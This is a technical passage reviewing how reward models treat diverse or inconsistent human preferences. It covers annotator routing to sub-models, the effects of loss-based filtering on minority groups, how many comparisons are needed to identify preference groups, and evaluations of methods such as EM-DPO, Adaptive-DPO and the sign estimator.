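Most of the people who lose from routing by likelihood alone are in the majority. When the minority's share is 10%, about 15 majority members receive the minority's response, while eight minority members get the response they prefer. Whether this is an improvement depends on how much more weight the developer gives to the minority, who never get their preferred response from the pooled model.

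When the minority is small, routing changes the prediction only slightly for minority members absorbed into the majority cluster. Their true rate of choosing A is 30%, and the pooled model predicts 66%. Weighted routing absorbs 47% of the minority and gives them a prediction of 70%, while routing by likelihood alone absorbs 16% and gives them 76%. All three predictions are poor. With a 40% minority, the pooled prediction would be 54%, and absorbed members would lose more from routing because it removes most of the people like them from the model used for them.

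## What happens to people whose preferences look inconsistent?

Some annotators fit every sub-model poorly, whatever the size of their group. Best-fit routing still assigns each of them to one, and many developers also drop or down-weight data that fit badly. How much this loses depends on why the fit is poor.

### Four reasons for a poor fit

Suppose that a developer has trained two sub-models. For every pair of responses, the first sub-model predicts that a person will prefer the shorter one with probability 0.8, and the second predicts this with probability 0.2. Four hypothetical people each judge ten pairs and pick the shorter response in six of them.

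- The careless person always prefers the shorter response but reads only two of the pairs. On the other eight, this person clicks at random, and four of the clicks land on the longer response.
- The undecided person leans only weakly toward brevity and would pick the shorter response about 60% of the time if the same pair came up again and again.
- The context-dependent person wants short answers to factual questions and long answers to medical ones. Six of the ten prompts are factual and four are medical.
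- The rule-following person picks the shorter response if both are about equally accurate, and the more accurate one if the difference is large. In four of the pairs, the longer response is much more accurate.

No reward model that scores each response separately can express this last rule. Someone following it might compare a short response, a medium one that is slightly more accurate, and a long one that is slightly more accurate still. They would prefer short to medium and medium to long, but long to short, because the two small differences in accuracy add up to a large one. The scores would have to satisfy $r_{\text{short}}>r_{\text{medium}}>r_{\text{long}}>r_{\text{short}}$, which is impossible.

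Under the first sub-model, each of the four people has the same average loss:

$$-\frac{6\ln 0.8+4\ln 0.2}{10}\approx 0.78$$

Best-fit routing assigns all four people to the first sub-model because the second has a higher loss, 1.05. But the first sub-model's predictions for them are still worse than guessing, which has a loss of 0.69. Soft assignment with equal priors gives nearly the same result, with 94% of each person's weight going to the first sub-model. RE-PO's reliability estimate doesn't distinguish the four people either. If the first sub-model is held fixed, the estimate converges to 0.67 for all of them.

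Other information would tell them apart, as the table shows.

| Person | Average loss | Same choice if the ten pairs are repeated | What would improve the fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Careless | 0.78 | about 6 in 10 | More attention |
| Undecided | 0.78 | about 5 in 10 | A prediction closer to 0.6 |
| Context-dependent | 0.78 | 10 in 10 | Letting the score depend on the topic |
| Rule-following | 0.78 | 10 in 10 | A model that compares the two responses directly |

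Discarding the random clicks would lose nothing. The undecided person's choices contain a weak preference, and the last two people have definite values that a developer would lose by treating their choices as noise. Members of a coherent group would look just as inconsistent if the developer had trained too few sub-models for the group to have its own.

### How common is each reason?

Researchers have mostly studied these reasons separately. *Diverging Preferences* looked at disagreement between people in two preference datasets, MultiPref (about 10,000 pairs of responses) and HelpSteer2 (about 12,000). Three to five people judged each pair. They disagreed about which response was better in 39% of the MultiPref pairs and 24% of the HelpSteer2 pairs, not counting pairs where nobody had more than a slight preference. The researchers then read samples of the disputed pairs and recorded what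 seemed to have caused each disagreement, allowing several causes per pair.

| Apparent cause | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Format | 20% | 32% |
| Underspecified prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |

One pair of responses, 356 and 53 words long, answers a user who asks whether a gold or a silver necklace makes a better gift. Overall, factors such as verbosity, complexity and the interpretation of underspecified prompts influenced over 75% of the disagreements. This is good evidence that most disagreement isn't simply a failure to notice the better response. But the researchers inferred the causes from the text without asking the annotators, so a disagreement on the necklace pair would have counted as one about length even if one annotator had clicked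 at random. The last row doesn't measure carelessness either, since some annotators may have noticed a mistake and considered it minor.

*Position* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) examines inconsistency within individuals, using two datasets of human ratings from 0 to 100 rather than comparisons. In PRISM, people from many countries rated chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful various prompts were. The researchers paired very similar items rated by the same person and counted a pair as inconsistent if the ratings differed by 15 points or more. Overall, 20% of pairs in PRISM and 36% in PluriHarms were inconsistent. The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. The gap between 20% and 56% in PRISM suggests that people with many pairs were fairly consistent, and that the median depends on people who had only a few.

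When two PluriHarms prompts meant the same thing, 71% of pairs of ratings were within 15 points of each other, 12% differed by 16 to 30 points and 17% differed by more. One person gave 100 to a request to override a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. Demographic, ideological, psychological and behavioral variables explained little or none of the variation in people's consistency. People who had passed attention checks also gave inconsistent ratings. So a developer probably can't solve the problem by finding and removing a few bad annotators.

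Ghafouri and colleagues classified 44 cases in PRISM where an annotator rated identical content at least 15 points apart. They attributed 57% to having no real opinion, 32% to opinions formed on the spot and 9% to failures such as not reading carefully. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100. The researchers classified cases partly by content, assuming that nobody has a real opinion about a routine greeting, so inattention may explain more than 9% of the cases. Checking for inconsistent ratings also misses people who are consistent but interpret the task differently. An annotator who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will give stable ratings that a model trained on everyone else predicts poorly.

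People may also fail to notice when somebody changes their answer. In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) asked 50 online participants to choose between chatbot responses and then explain their choices. Four times per participant, or 200 times in total, the explanation page presented the rejected response as the chosen one. Participants failed to report 91% of these swaps, and 39 of the 50 reported none. Psychologists call this choice blindness. A written justification is therefore weak evidence that a choice reflects a settled view. The experiment doesn't show that the original choices were random, because Wu swapped the responses after participants had chosen and didn't ask them to choose again. Some explanations described the response the participant had originally picked.

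A person who accepts both responses can also look inconsistent when forced to choose between them. In *Hidden Consensus*, Chua, Lee and colleagues (2026) asked 20 Malaysians to mark responses as acceptable or not. Three people judged the same three responses to each of 107 prompts. For example, both 1957, when Malaya became independent, and 1963, when Malaysia was formed, can be acceptable answers for the date of Malaysia's independence. On 79% of the prompts, at least two people accepted more than one response.

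That percentage is less informative than it sounds. Participants accepted 65% of all responses, and if they had accepted that share at random, about 80% of the prompts would have met the same standard. The acceptance rate itself is more useful, because it means participants accepted almost two of the three responses to each prompt on average. If a developer had made them pick only one, many of their choices would have been close to arbitrary.

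Together, these studies suggest that unstable judgment is common and that carelessness explains only some of the poor fits. They do not show how often people follow a coherent rule that a reward model cannot represent.

### The case for dropping data that fit poorly

Wrong labels damage reward models. Wu trained reward models on a public dataset of human comparisons after reversing some of the labels at random. Reversing 16% of the labels halved the average gap between the scores that the smaller of two models gave the two responses. Halving the gap for the larger model took 33%. Standard accuracy fell by only 0.9 percentage points when 10% of the labels were reversed, so it hardly revealed the problem. When half the labels were reversed, using the reward model to pick the best of up to 64 responses worked no better than picking at random.

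The usual remedy in image classification is small-loss selection, which trains only on the examples that a partly trained model already fits well. Gui, Wang and Tian (2021), in *Towards Understanding Deep Learning from Noisy Labels with Small-Loss Criterion*, proved when this works. Let $T_{ij}$ be the probability that an example whose true class is $i$ carries the label $j$. The ideal model for such data predicts these probabilities, so an example with true class $i$ and label $j$ has the loss $-\ln T_{ij}$. Among examples labeled $j$, the correct ones therefore have the smaller loss if

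$$T_{jj}>T_{ij}\quad\text{for every } i\neq j$$

The full theorem also requires correct labels to be more common than any one kind of error within each true class. If annotators mislabel 20% of the images in each of two classes, an ideal model's loss is 0.22 for correct labels and 1.61 for wrong ones, so the two are easy to separate. A model that is only close to ideal can also separate them, as long as its predicted probabilities are off by less than half the difference between $T_{jj}$ and $T_{ij}$, or 0.3 in this example.

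Gui and colleagues tested their version of the method on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small photographs in ten classes, after replacing half the labels with random ones. Ordinary training ended at 55% accuracy because the network eventually memorized the wrong labels, while training on the selected examples ended at 88%. Ordinary training had reached 85% before the network began to memorize, so stopping early would have achieved most of the gain.

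The theorem assumes that each example has one true label. Suppose instead that 80% of people prefer response A and 20% prefer B, and that nobody makes mistakes. The losses are again 0.22 and 1.61, so the filter would separate the two groups as cleanly as it separated correct labels from errors, and would discard every choice the minority made.

### What a loss filter removes

In *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025) showed that small-loss selection can eliminate rare classes even when their labels are correct. They trained models on about 7,000 images of seven kinds of skin lesion, one much more common than the rest, and added synthetic errors to 20% of the labels. They then applied co-teaching, in which two networks each choose small-loss examples for the other to train on.

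Co-teaching kept nearly all the correctly labeled images of the most common class. Early in training, it discarded every correctly labeled image of two rare classes, and its accuracy on both was zero. The networks had not yet learned to recognize the rare lesions, so their correct labels had a higher loss than most of the wrong labels in the dataset. Gui and colleagues had recommended choosing examples separately within each class because losses in different classes are not comparable.

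Overall accuracy was 73% with co-teaching and 80% with ordinary training. When Ma and colleagues raised the error rate to 50%, co-teaching did better overall, at 66% against 55%. But it still did worse than ordinary training on most classes, and its advantage came from the most common class. A developer who looked only at overall accuracy would miss this and conclude that the filter helps when labels are very noisy.

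A further experiment supports the explanation that class size is the cause. On a dataset of tissue images with roughly equal classes, co-teaching beat ordinary training in every class. The researchers then removed images until the largest class was 100 times the size of the smallest. Co-teaching still had higher overall accuracy than ordinary training but did worse on the rare classes.

A specialist can check the labels on these images. With preferences, the equivalent of a rare class is a group that nobody has identified, so a developer can't simply apply the filter within each group. In the earlier example of 90 majority members and 10 minority members, if each person makes one comparison, there are on average 66 choices of A and 34 of B. A pooled model gives A a probability of 0.66, so every B choice fits worse than every A choice. Dropping the 20 worst-fitting comparisons removes only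 B choices, and the model's estimate for A rises to 0.83. The minority loses 41% of its comparisons and the majority loses 18%.

The dropped comparisons are in effect another cluster, for which the developer trains no sub-model, so filtering produces the same selection bias as hard assignment.

A loss filter also tends to miss the most harmful labeling errors. If a model gives one response a probability of 0.55, the loss is 0.60 when a person picks that response and 0.80 when a wrong label reverses the choice. At a probability of 0.95, the losses are 0.05 and 3.00. A filter that drops pairs with a loss above 1 therefore catches wrong labels only where the model gives one response a high probability. Wu found that errors on close pairs do more harm. Reversing the labels of the 30% of pairs with the smallest score gaps changed 40% of one reward model's choices between responses, compared with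 23% for the 30% with the largest gaps. So the filter keeps the more harmful errors and removes labels that strongly contradict the model's predictions, which is where one would expect to find a minority's distinctive values.

### How preference researchers treat poor fits

The simplest approach is to leave out pairs on which people disagree, as the original release of HelpSteer2 did when disagreement was high. Another is to train on the majority vote. Keeping every vote isn't enough to make a reward model reflect disagreement, because the reward models in *Diverging Preferences* were about as decisive on disputed pairs as on agreed ones even when trained on all the votes.

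**Agreement with a trusted model.** Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, used human checks and a filter to select 26 million comparisons from 40 million. In the first stage, annotators verified a sample under strict rules, using search engines to check factual claims and running code to test it. For each verified comparison that the reward model got wrong, the researchers retrieved up to eight similar ones, which language models labeled using the human examples as a guide. The researchers therefore added more data of the kind the model fit poorly, and they repeated this process eight times.

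In the second stage, which used no human annotators, the pipeline kept a comparison without further checks if the reward model agreed with its label confidently enough. This filtered comparisons by how well they fit the model, but it probably removed few human judgments, because the researchers had put all the comparisons that humans had originally labeled into the first stage.

One of the resulting models, with 8 billion parameters, predicted 70.6% of the choices in a benchmark of real human preferences, compared with 64.2% for the best earlier open reward models in the comparison. A benchmark average can't show whether the models serve people with unusual preferences, and the pipeline uses everyone's comparisons to train a single score.

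In *When Preferences Diverge*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) propose Adaptive-DPO, a version of DPO for models that generate images. It reduces the influence of what they call minority samples, which they acknowledge include both mistakes and valid but unusual tastes. In one of their examples, they asked 25 people to choose between two pictures, and 18 preferred the one that the dataset's annotator had rejected. The annotator's choice therefore counts as a minority sample, although seven people agreed with it.

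The method compares several versions of the model from different points in training. Let $c$ be high if these versions tend to contradict the recorded choice, and let $s$ be the variance of their judgments. The comparison then receives the weight

$$W=\frac{1}{1+k\,s\,c}$$

where $k$ was 10 for the smaller of the two image models they tested. If $c=0.9$ and $s=0.5$, the weight is 0.18. If the versions contradict the choice just as strongly but nearly agree with one another, so that $s=0.01$, the weight is 0.92. The formula therefore reduces the influence of unstable cases most and could spare a minority choice that the model rejects steadily.

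Zhang and colleagues tested Adaptive-DPO by reversing 20% of the labels in a dataset of human choices between images. Ordinary DPO scored 0.00 on ImageReward, an automatic measure of image quality, and Adaptive-DPO scored 0.34. On the original data, the two methods scored 0.16 and 0.43. This shows that Adaptive-DPO works well despite random errors. But the researchers scored the images with automatic models of general preference and aesthetic quality, so we can't tell from the scores whether the seven people in the example would be more or less satisfied with the images.

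**Keeping the disagreements.** Oh, Deepak and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models*, did the opposite of small-loss selection. They wanted a reward model for each of seven countries, including Chile, Israel and South Africa, and used human preferences from PRISM. They started with a global reward model, trained on broad preference data, and kept only the comparisons that it got wrong, on the assumption that these reveal what is distinctive about a country. Their full method also reduces the weight of a comparison if the global model disagrees strongly:

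$$W=\min\big(e^{(r_+-r_-)/\beta},\,1\big)$$

Here $r_+$ and $r_-$ are the global model's scores for the person's chosen and rejected responses. With $\beta=1$, the weight is 0.61 if the rejected response scores half a point higher and 0.14 if it scores two points higher. The table gives average accuracy across the seven countries for the smaller of two reward models.

| Training method | All comparisons | Comparisons the global model gets wrong |
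|---|---|---|
| All of the country's data | 62.1% | 27.4% |
| Filter only | 46.9% | 63.0% |
| Weights only | 61.1% | 18.2% |
| Filter and weights | 62.7% | 40.6% |
| Filter and weights, tuned | 63.4% | 28.7% |

The model trained with the filter alone did worse than chance because its training data contained only cases the global model got wrong. The effect was clearer in the larger reward model, whose accuracy fell to 39.1%, close to the 37.5% that would have come from reversing every judgment of the global model. Selecting only poorly fitting data therefore biases a model, just as selecting only well-fitting data does.

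Adding the weights restored the accuracy. The untuned combination did slightly better than ordinary training overall and much better on the comparisons where a country's annotators differ from the global model. Tuning raised overall accuracy a little more but lost most of the gain on those comparisons. The tuned filter also keeps comparisons that the global model predicts correctly but with a probability below 0.7, so the training data no longer consists only of disagreements. For the larger reward model, the combination did slightly worse overall than ordinary training.

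Oh and colleagues argue that a strong disagreement is more likely to be an error, and regard high accuracy on the disputed comparisons as a possible sign of bias. They acknowledge that their measure of disagreement doesn't show which preferences are authentic. Their weights would reduce the influence of a careless click and a deeply held local value by the same amount if the global model disagreed equally with both.

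### When filtering is justified

The case for filtering is strongest for questions with checkable answers, such as whether a program runs or a historical claim is true. Liu and colleagues recorded how objective and how controversial each comparison was. A developer could use such labels to filter factual comparisons but not matters of taste.

For other questions, the developer needs evidence of error besides a poor fit, such as failed attention checks or different answers to a repeated question. Even a consistency check can change whose views count. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of the annotators rated prompts 13 points more harmful on average than the less consistent half, possibly because people who rate nearly everything close to 100 have little room to be inconsistent. Removing the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether a prompt was harmful in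 18.6% of cases. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether such filtering improves reward models.

A simple calculation shows how much the error rate matters. Suppose that a share $m$ of people prefer B, everyone else prefers A, and each person makes a mistake with probability $e$. A filter that drops all B choices removes $(1-m)e$ errors and $m(1-e)$ genuine preferences. It removes more errors than preferences only if

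$$e>m$$

If 5% of choices are errors and 10% of people are in the minority, 68% of the comparisons the filter drops are genuine preferences. If the minority is only 1% of people, 84% of the dropped comparisons are errors, so an audit of the discarded data would make the filter look accurate. In both cases, the filter removes 95% of the minority's comparisons and keeps only those in which minority members chose A by mistake.

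## How many kinds of preference can the data reveal, and what happens to the rest?

A developer who keeps every comparison still has to decide how many sub-models to train. The data may not be enough to determine the number, because very different populations can produce the same records when each person makes only a few comparisons.

### How many comparisons it takes to see a group

Suppose half of all recorded choices are A and half are B. The population may be divided, with half the people always choosing A and half always choosing B, or undecided, with everyone choosing at random. If each person makes only one comparison, the two cases produce the same data, no matter how many people take part. Asking each person the same question again would distinguish them, because nobody in the divided population would change their answer, while about half the people in the undecided one would.

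With less extreme preferences or more groups, two comparisons are not enough. Suppose that there are $K$ groups, that group $k$ makes up a share $\pi_k$ of the population, and that its members choose A with probability $p_k$. If each person makes $n$ comparisons, the data show how many people chose A zero times, once, and so on up to $n$ times. These frequencies add up to one, so they supply $n$ independent numbers. The groups have $K$ unknown probabilities and $K-1$ unknown shares, so in general the data can determine them only if

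$$n\ \ge\ 2K-1$$

With unlimited people, this many comparisons are also enough. The frequencies determine the population averages of $p, p^2, \dots, p^n$. Suppose two sets of $K$ groups have the same averages up to the power $2K-1$. Together they contain at most $2K$ values of $p$, and at each value we can subtract the share in one set from the share in the other. If we multiply each difference by the value of a polynomial at that $p$, the products sum to zero for every polynomial of degree up to $2K-1$. For each value of $p$, one such polynomial is nonzero there and zero at all the others, so every difference is zero and the two sets are the same.

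Two groups therefore need three comparisons per person, three groups need five, and ten groups need 19. In the earlier example, 90% of people choose A with probability 0.7 and 10% with probability 0.3. Suppose that in another population, half the people choose A with probability 0.78 and half with probability 0.54. In both populations, someone who makes two comparisons picks A twice with probability 0.45, once with probability 0.42 and never with probability 0.13. With only two comparisons per person, the developer therefore can't tell whether 10% of people prefer B or everyone prefers A at least slightly.

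With three comparisons per person, the populations differ slightly. In one, 31.1% of people choose A all three times, and in the other, 31.6% do. The difference across all the totals would reach two standard errors with about 2,200 people, or with about 340 if each person made five comparisons.

### Why three responses reveal more than two

The condition above applies when one probability describes a person's choices on every question. In *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026) consider questions that vary. Each response has known features, such as length or politeness, and a person's reward for it is the sum of those features weighted by that person's $\beta$. They ask whether one choice from each of infinitely many people reveals how $\beta$ is distributed in the population.

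If the choice is between two responses, it doesn't. Suppose that half the people have weights $\beta$ and half have exactly the opposite weights. For any pair whose features differ by $\Delta$, the share of people who choose the first response is

$$\tfrac12\,\sigma(\beta^\top\Delta)+\tfrac12\,\sigma(-\beta^\top\Delta)=\tfrac12$$

When a population consists of two equal groups with opposed preferences, their answers cancel out, and the population looks the same as one without any preferences, whatever questions the developer asks. Two such groups within a larger population are hidden in the same way.

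The proof depends on the groups having exactly opposite preferences. If they don't, sufficiently varied questions could in principle reveal the groups, even with one comparison per person, because a mixture of logistic curves has a different shape from a single logistic curve. But this requires people's choices to follow the logistic formula exactly, and a small departure from it could hide a group or create a false one.

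Asking people to pick their favorite of three responses solves the problem. Suppose that a long, a medium and a short response have the feature values 1, 0 and −1. Half the people have a weight of 3 on length and the other half have −3. Every pair still splits 50–50, but choices among all three do not:

| Population | Long | Medium | Short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Divided | 47.6% | 4.7% | 47.6% |
| Undecided | 33.3% | 33.3% | 33.3% |

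Few people in the divided population want the compromise. In 2012, the economist Jeremy Fox and colleagues proved a general theorem that Chidambaram and colleagues apply to preference data. It shows that learning each person's favorite out of three responses is enough to identify the whole distribution of $\beta$ if the features vary enough, the responses people see are unrelated to their tastes, and extreme tastes are not too common.

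The theorem assumes unlimited people and a linear reward, so it doesn't establish how much data a developer needs. If the weights in the example were 0.5 and −0.5, the medium response would get 30.7% of the choices instead of 33.3%, and detecting the difference would take about 1,300 people. Recovering the distribution also doesn't show who belongs to which group. Someone who picks the medium response is equally likely to come from either half.

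The alternative is to collect many comparisons from each person. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a person's weights can be calculated from their choice probabilities if the comparisons vary in as many independent ways as there are features. A reward model with 1,000 features would need at least 1,000 comparisons from each person. Assuming that people fall into a few groups whose members share the same weights reduces this number.

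### EM-DPO and its tests

Chidambaram and colleagues also propose a training method, EM-DPO. It starts with $K$ copies of a chatbot and trains them with soft assignment, re-estimating the cluster weights in each round. To handle choices among three or more responses, the method replaces the Bradley–Terry formula with

$$P_k(y_w\mid x)=\frac{\big[\pi_k(y_w\mid x)/\pi_0(y_w\mid x)\big]^{b}}{\sum_{y}\big[\pi_k(y\mid x)/\pi_0(y\mid x)\big]^{b}}$$

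where $y_w$ is the chosen response, $\pi_k$ is copy $k$, $\pi_0$ is the original chatbot and $b$ is a constant. The sum covers all the responses on offer. A copy fits a choice well if training has made the chosen response more likely, relative to the original chatbot, than the others.

One test simulated people with three invented personalities, in shares of 30%, 30% and 40%. The first two personalities were exact opposites. Each simulated person made one choice about which phrase suited them best. The table shows how often the best model for each personality predicted that personality's choices.

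| Training method | Personality 1 | Personality 2, its opposite | Personality 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One model for everyone | 53.2% | 51.2% | 66.6% |
| EM-DPO, two options | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| EM-DPO, three options | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Separate models, personalities known | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

The third option helped the two opposed personalities, as the theory predicts, but for Personality 3 the single model did better than either version of EM-DPO. Some of the gain may come from the extra information in a three-way choice, since a *k*-means baseline also gained about 1.5 points on the opposed personalities. All the EM-DPO results are far below those of the models with known personalities, although those models also had more data. Three options made the groups identifiable in theory, but EM-DPO recovered only part of the difference between them.

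The other test simulated people from four countries using opinion polls, with 32 questions each. For Britain, the smallest group at 15%, accuracy rose from 68.1% with one model to 71.0% with EM-DPO. It also rose for Pakistan but fell for Indonesia and Mexico, and the average across countries rose by only half a point. The simulation drew each answer from the country's poll results without regard to the person's other answers, so the test leaves out groups within a country whose members give related answers to several questions.

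Both tests scored each group using the sub-model that suited it best, so they don't show whether the method would have given people that sub-model. Both also used four sub-models, even for the three personalities. Chidambaram and colleagues chose this number using validation data from every group. In that data, the score gaps peaked or leveled off at four sub-models, while accuracy showed no trend. A developer can't choose the number this way for a group nobody knows about.

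The procedure for combining the sub-models into one chatbot has the same limitation. It minimizes the largest loss of any cluster, and on the poll data it reduced that loss from 3.18 with a single model to 1.73. But it protects only the clusters that EM-DPO has found, and a group without a cluster has no influence on the result.

### Choosing the number of clusters

Statistical criteria can favor a number of clusters that hides the difference the developer cares about. Mohammadi, Shahedi and colleagues (2026) encountered this problem in *Learning Sexism Detection Using Multi-Agent Perspectivist Preference Optimization*, with human annotators who had labeled tweets as sexist or not. They described each annotator by three numbers: how often the annotator answered YES, how often they agreed with the majority, and how evenly their answers were divided (entropy). They then clustered the annotators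 with *k*-means instead of routing them by likelihood.

For the 390 Spanish annotators, the silhouette score, which measures how compact and well separated clusters are, was highest with two clusters. One of them contained people who answered YES to between 7% and 89% of tweets. Two of the three numbers used for clustering ignore whether a person leans toward YES or NO. Someone who says YES to 20% of tweets has the same entropy as someone who says YES to 80%, and both may often disagree with the majority. Choosing the number of clusters by silhouette score therefore grouped people who were unusual in opposite ways.

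| Clusters | Silhouette score | Average distance from own cluster's YES rate | Smallest gap between clusters' YES rates | Smallest cluster |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.465 | 9.9 points | 18.8 points | 19% |
| 3 | 0.349 | 5.9 points | 20.4 points | 17% |
| 4 | 0.355 | 6.7 points | 2.4 points | 14% |

Mohammadi and colleagues chose three clusters, with average YES rates of 27%, 47% and 68%. This fits the annotators better, but the researchers could see the problem only because they had decided in advance that YES rates mattered. With five clusters, the smallest held 3% of the annotators, about 12 people, and two clusters had nearly the same YES rate. The researchers regarded this as fragmentation, which it probably was, though a real group of 12 people could look the same.

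Among the English annotators, the clusters were not significantly associated with gender, age, ethnicity, education or country. A developer who hoped to find these groups by recruiting a demographically balanced panel would probably have missed them.

Finding suitable clusters also didn't guarantee that the models represented them. Mohammadi and colleagues fine-tuned one language model per cluster, then trained it further with DPO on tweets where the clusters disagreed. In English, one cluster had a YES rate of 21.5%, but its model answered YES to 1.5% of tweets. Another cluster's rate was 63.5%, and its model's was 95.3%. Training on disagreements alone distorted what the models learned. Adding tweets on which the clusters agreed brought the models' rates back to 22.8% and 55.0%.

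The combined accuracy of the three models did not reveal this. In one of the Spanish tests, the two outer models answered YES to 0% and 99.7% of tweets, yet the majority vote scored higher than under any other training method. The outer models' votes canceled out on nearly every tweet, so the middle model decided the result.

In other studies, the number of clusters depends on how the researchers collected the data. In *Beyond Majority Voting*, Belay, Ahmad and colleagues (2026) grouped human annotators by how often they gave the same labels in tasks such as detecting hate speech. They set the number of clusters to the smallest number of people who labeled any one text, usually three. They sorted eleven annotators of Nigerian Pidgin into three clusters because three people had labeled each text, regardless of how many kinds of view the eleven held.

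Voting with one model per cluster beat voting with one model per annotator on 11 of 15 datasets. But Belay and colleagues scored the results against the majority's labels, so a model that perfectly reproduced a minority's judgments would have lost points wherever the minority disagreed. The scores show that clustering uses scarce data well, but they don't show whether it preserves minority views.

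### When more sub-models make the estimate worse

*The Sign Estimator* directly tests best-fit routing with different numbers of sub-models ($K$). The researchers built 200 simulated personas from interviews with real people and asked a language model how likely each persona was to prefer one response over another, for 43,834 pairs. They then drew 4,000 users from these personas, with five comparisons each. Routing with two sub-models estimated the population's average preferences better than one pooled model did, but routing with three or five gave worse estimates than with two.

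The researchers suggest that each sub-model may have had less data, or that the loop may have settled on a poor solution. They measured success by comparing the average of the fitted sub-models with the average of all 200 personas. A fifth sub-model could represent a small group well and still make the sub-models' average less accurate, so the experiment does not show that small groups would be better off with two sub-models.

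The same study proves that a pooled model gives less weight to people with strong preferences. Let $X$ be the difference in features between two responses, and assume that it follows a normal distribution with mean zero and covariance $\Sigma$. The pooled weights $\hat\beta$ make the predicted choices match the observed ones on average:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\sigma(X^\top\hat\beta)X\big]=\mathbb{E}_\beta\,\mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma(X^\top\beta)X\big]$$

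For normal variables, $\mathbb{E}[\sigma(X^\top\beta)X]$ equals $\Sigma\beta\,\mathbb{E}[\sigma'(X^\top\beta)]$, a result known as Stein's lemma. Applying it to both sides and canceling $\Sigma$ gives

$$\hat\beta\ \propto\ \mathbb{E}_\beta\big[w(\beta)\,\beta\big],\qquad w(\beta)=\mathbb{E}_X\big[\sigma'(X^\top\beta)\big]$$

The slope $\sigma'$ equals $\sigma(1-\sigma)$, the variance of a person's choice. It is largest when the person is undecided and close to zero when the choice is nearly certain. The pooled model therefore gives the most weight to people who choose almost at random, whereas the true average weights everyone equally.

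People with extremely strong preferences still influence the model, so the study overstates its result when it concludes that the model ignores them. As preferences grow stronger, the weight $w$ shrinks about as fast as $\beta$ grows, so a person's total contribution levels off instead of disappearing. The contribution is 0.21 when a typical score gap is 1, 0.34 when it is 3, and 0.39 when it is 10, close to the limit of 0.40. Someone with a typical gap of 10 therefore has slightly less than twice the influence of someone with a gap of 1.

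Pooling different preferences can reverse the model's decision. Suppose 70% of people value a response at 1, the other 30% value it at −10, and everyone values the alternative at 0. The response's average value is −2.3, but people choose it 51% of the time, so a pooled model ranks it above the alternative.

This is a fault if the developer wants to maximize average satisfaction, which requires counting strong preferences more, but not if the developer wants to give everyone an equal vote. The formula also infers the strength of a preference from how consistently a person chooses, and people can be very consistent about things they hardly care about. But when the members of a small group care a great deal about one issue, pooling removes the one advantage that could have made up for their small numbers.

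The study's own remedy, the sign estimator, works with anonymous comparisons. It trains a reward model to predict which response most people choose, not how often they choose it. Because anonymous comparisons generally don't determine the average reward, the method assumes that people's tastes vary symmetrically around the average. On the personas, where this assumption didn't hold exactly, the estimator reduced disagreement with the true average from about 12% to 8% and did better than routing.

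However, a small group with distinctive values makes the distribution asymmetric. In the example with values of 1 and −10, the sign estimator would choose the same response as the pooled model, because 51% is a majority. The sign estimator can improve the estimate of what people want on average, but it does not identify groups.

### Preferences that no sub-model has learned

A rule that picks the best of $K$ sub-models always picks one, even when none fits. Suppose a new person makes ten comparisons, with an average loss of 1.05 under one sub-model and 1.20 under the other. Both are worse than guessing, but soft assignment with equal priors still gives the first sub-model 82% of the weight. After 50 comparisons with the same average losses, its weight rises to 99.9%. Because the weights must add up to one, more evidence that the person fits neither sub-model appears as near certainty about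 the first.

Some methods can add a cluster. Zuccato, Vinciotti and Vitelli (2026), in *Bayesian nonparametric Mallows model for clustering preference data*, describe each cluster by a typical ranking of $n$ items, and people's own rankings become less likely the further they are from it. The algorithm repeatedly reassigns each person at random, with probabilities proportional to

$$\underbrace{N_c\,P(R\mid c)}_{\text{join cluster } c}\qquad\text{and}\qquad \underbrace{\psi\cdot\frac{1}{n!}}_{\text{open a new cluster}}$$

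where $N_c$ is the number of other people in the cluster, $R$ is the person's ranking and $\psi$ is a constant that the developer chooses. Since $n!$ is the number of possible rankings, a new cluster competes with the existing ones as if it were a random guess. Once someone has opened one, its typical ranking starts close to that person's own, so similar people can join.

This lets a person who fits the existing clusters poorly start a new one, but the fit has to be very poor. In their simulations, $\psi$ was 0.025. At that value, a person is as likely to start a new cluster as to join one with 50 members only if the existing cluster fits their data 2,000 times worse than random guessing. If a developer applied the same ratio to comparisons between two responses, someone with ten comparisons would need an average loss of about 1.45 under the existing cluster, and someone with 50 would need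 about 0.85. A larger $\psi$ would make new clusters more likely, but these models already tend to find too many clusters, especially when $\psi$ is large.

Zuccato and colleagues simulated 100 people in three groups of 50, 25 and 25. With about 30 comparisons per person, their method found the right number of clusters in 87% of datasets. They also tried fitting mixtures of different sizes and looking for the point where the fit stopped improving much, which found the right number in 33%. In one of the failures they show, their own method found only two clusters, although every group made up at least a quarter of the population.

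When tested on film ratings from 206 real people, the method found two clusters and gave the correct order of two films an average probability of 0.68, the same as an ordinary mixture model with two clusters. The held-out comparisons came from people whose other ratings were in the training data, so the test didn't measure how well the method predicts the preferences of new kinds of people.

Barreto, Dumoulin and colleagues (2025), in *Capturing Individual Human Preferences with Reward Features*, do without clusters. Their model learns a list of features $\phi$ from everyone's comparisons and gives each person $h$ their own weights:

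$$r_h(x,y)=\phi(x,y)^\top w_h$$

For a new person, the features stay fixed and the model learns only the weights, which takes few comparisons. Someone halfway between two groups gets weights in between, instead of being assigned to the nearer group.

The main test used simulated people who either liked or disliked each of 13 properties of a response, such as its length or the number of adverbs, which allows 8,192 kinds of people. After ten comparisons from each of 500 people who were not in the training data, the model predicted about 70% of their choices. Adjusting the last layer of an ordinary pooled reward model in the same way did not improve its predictions, which suggests that features learned without knowing who made each choice leave out much of what people disagree about.

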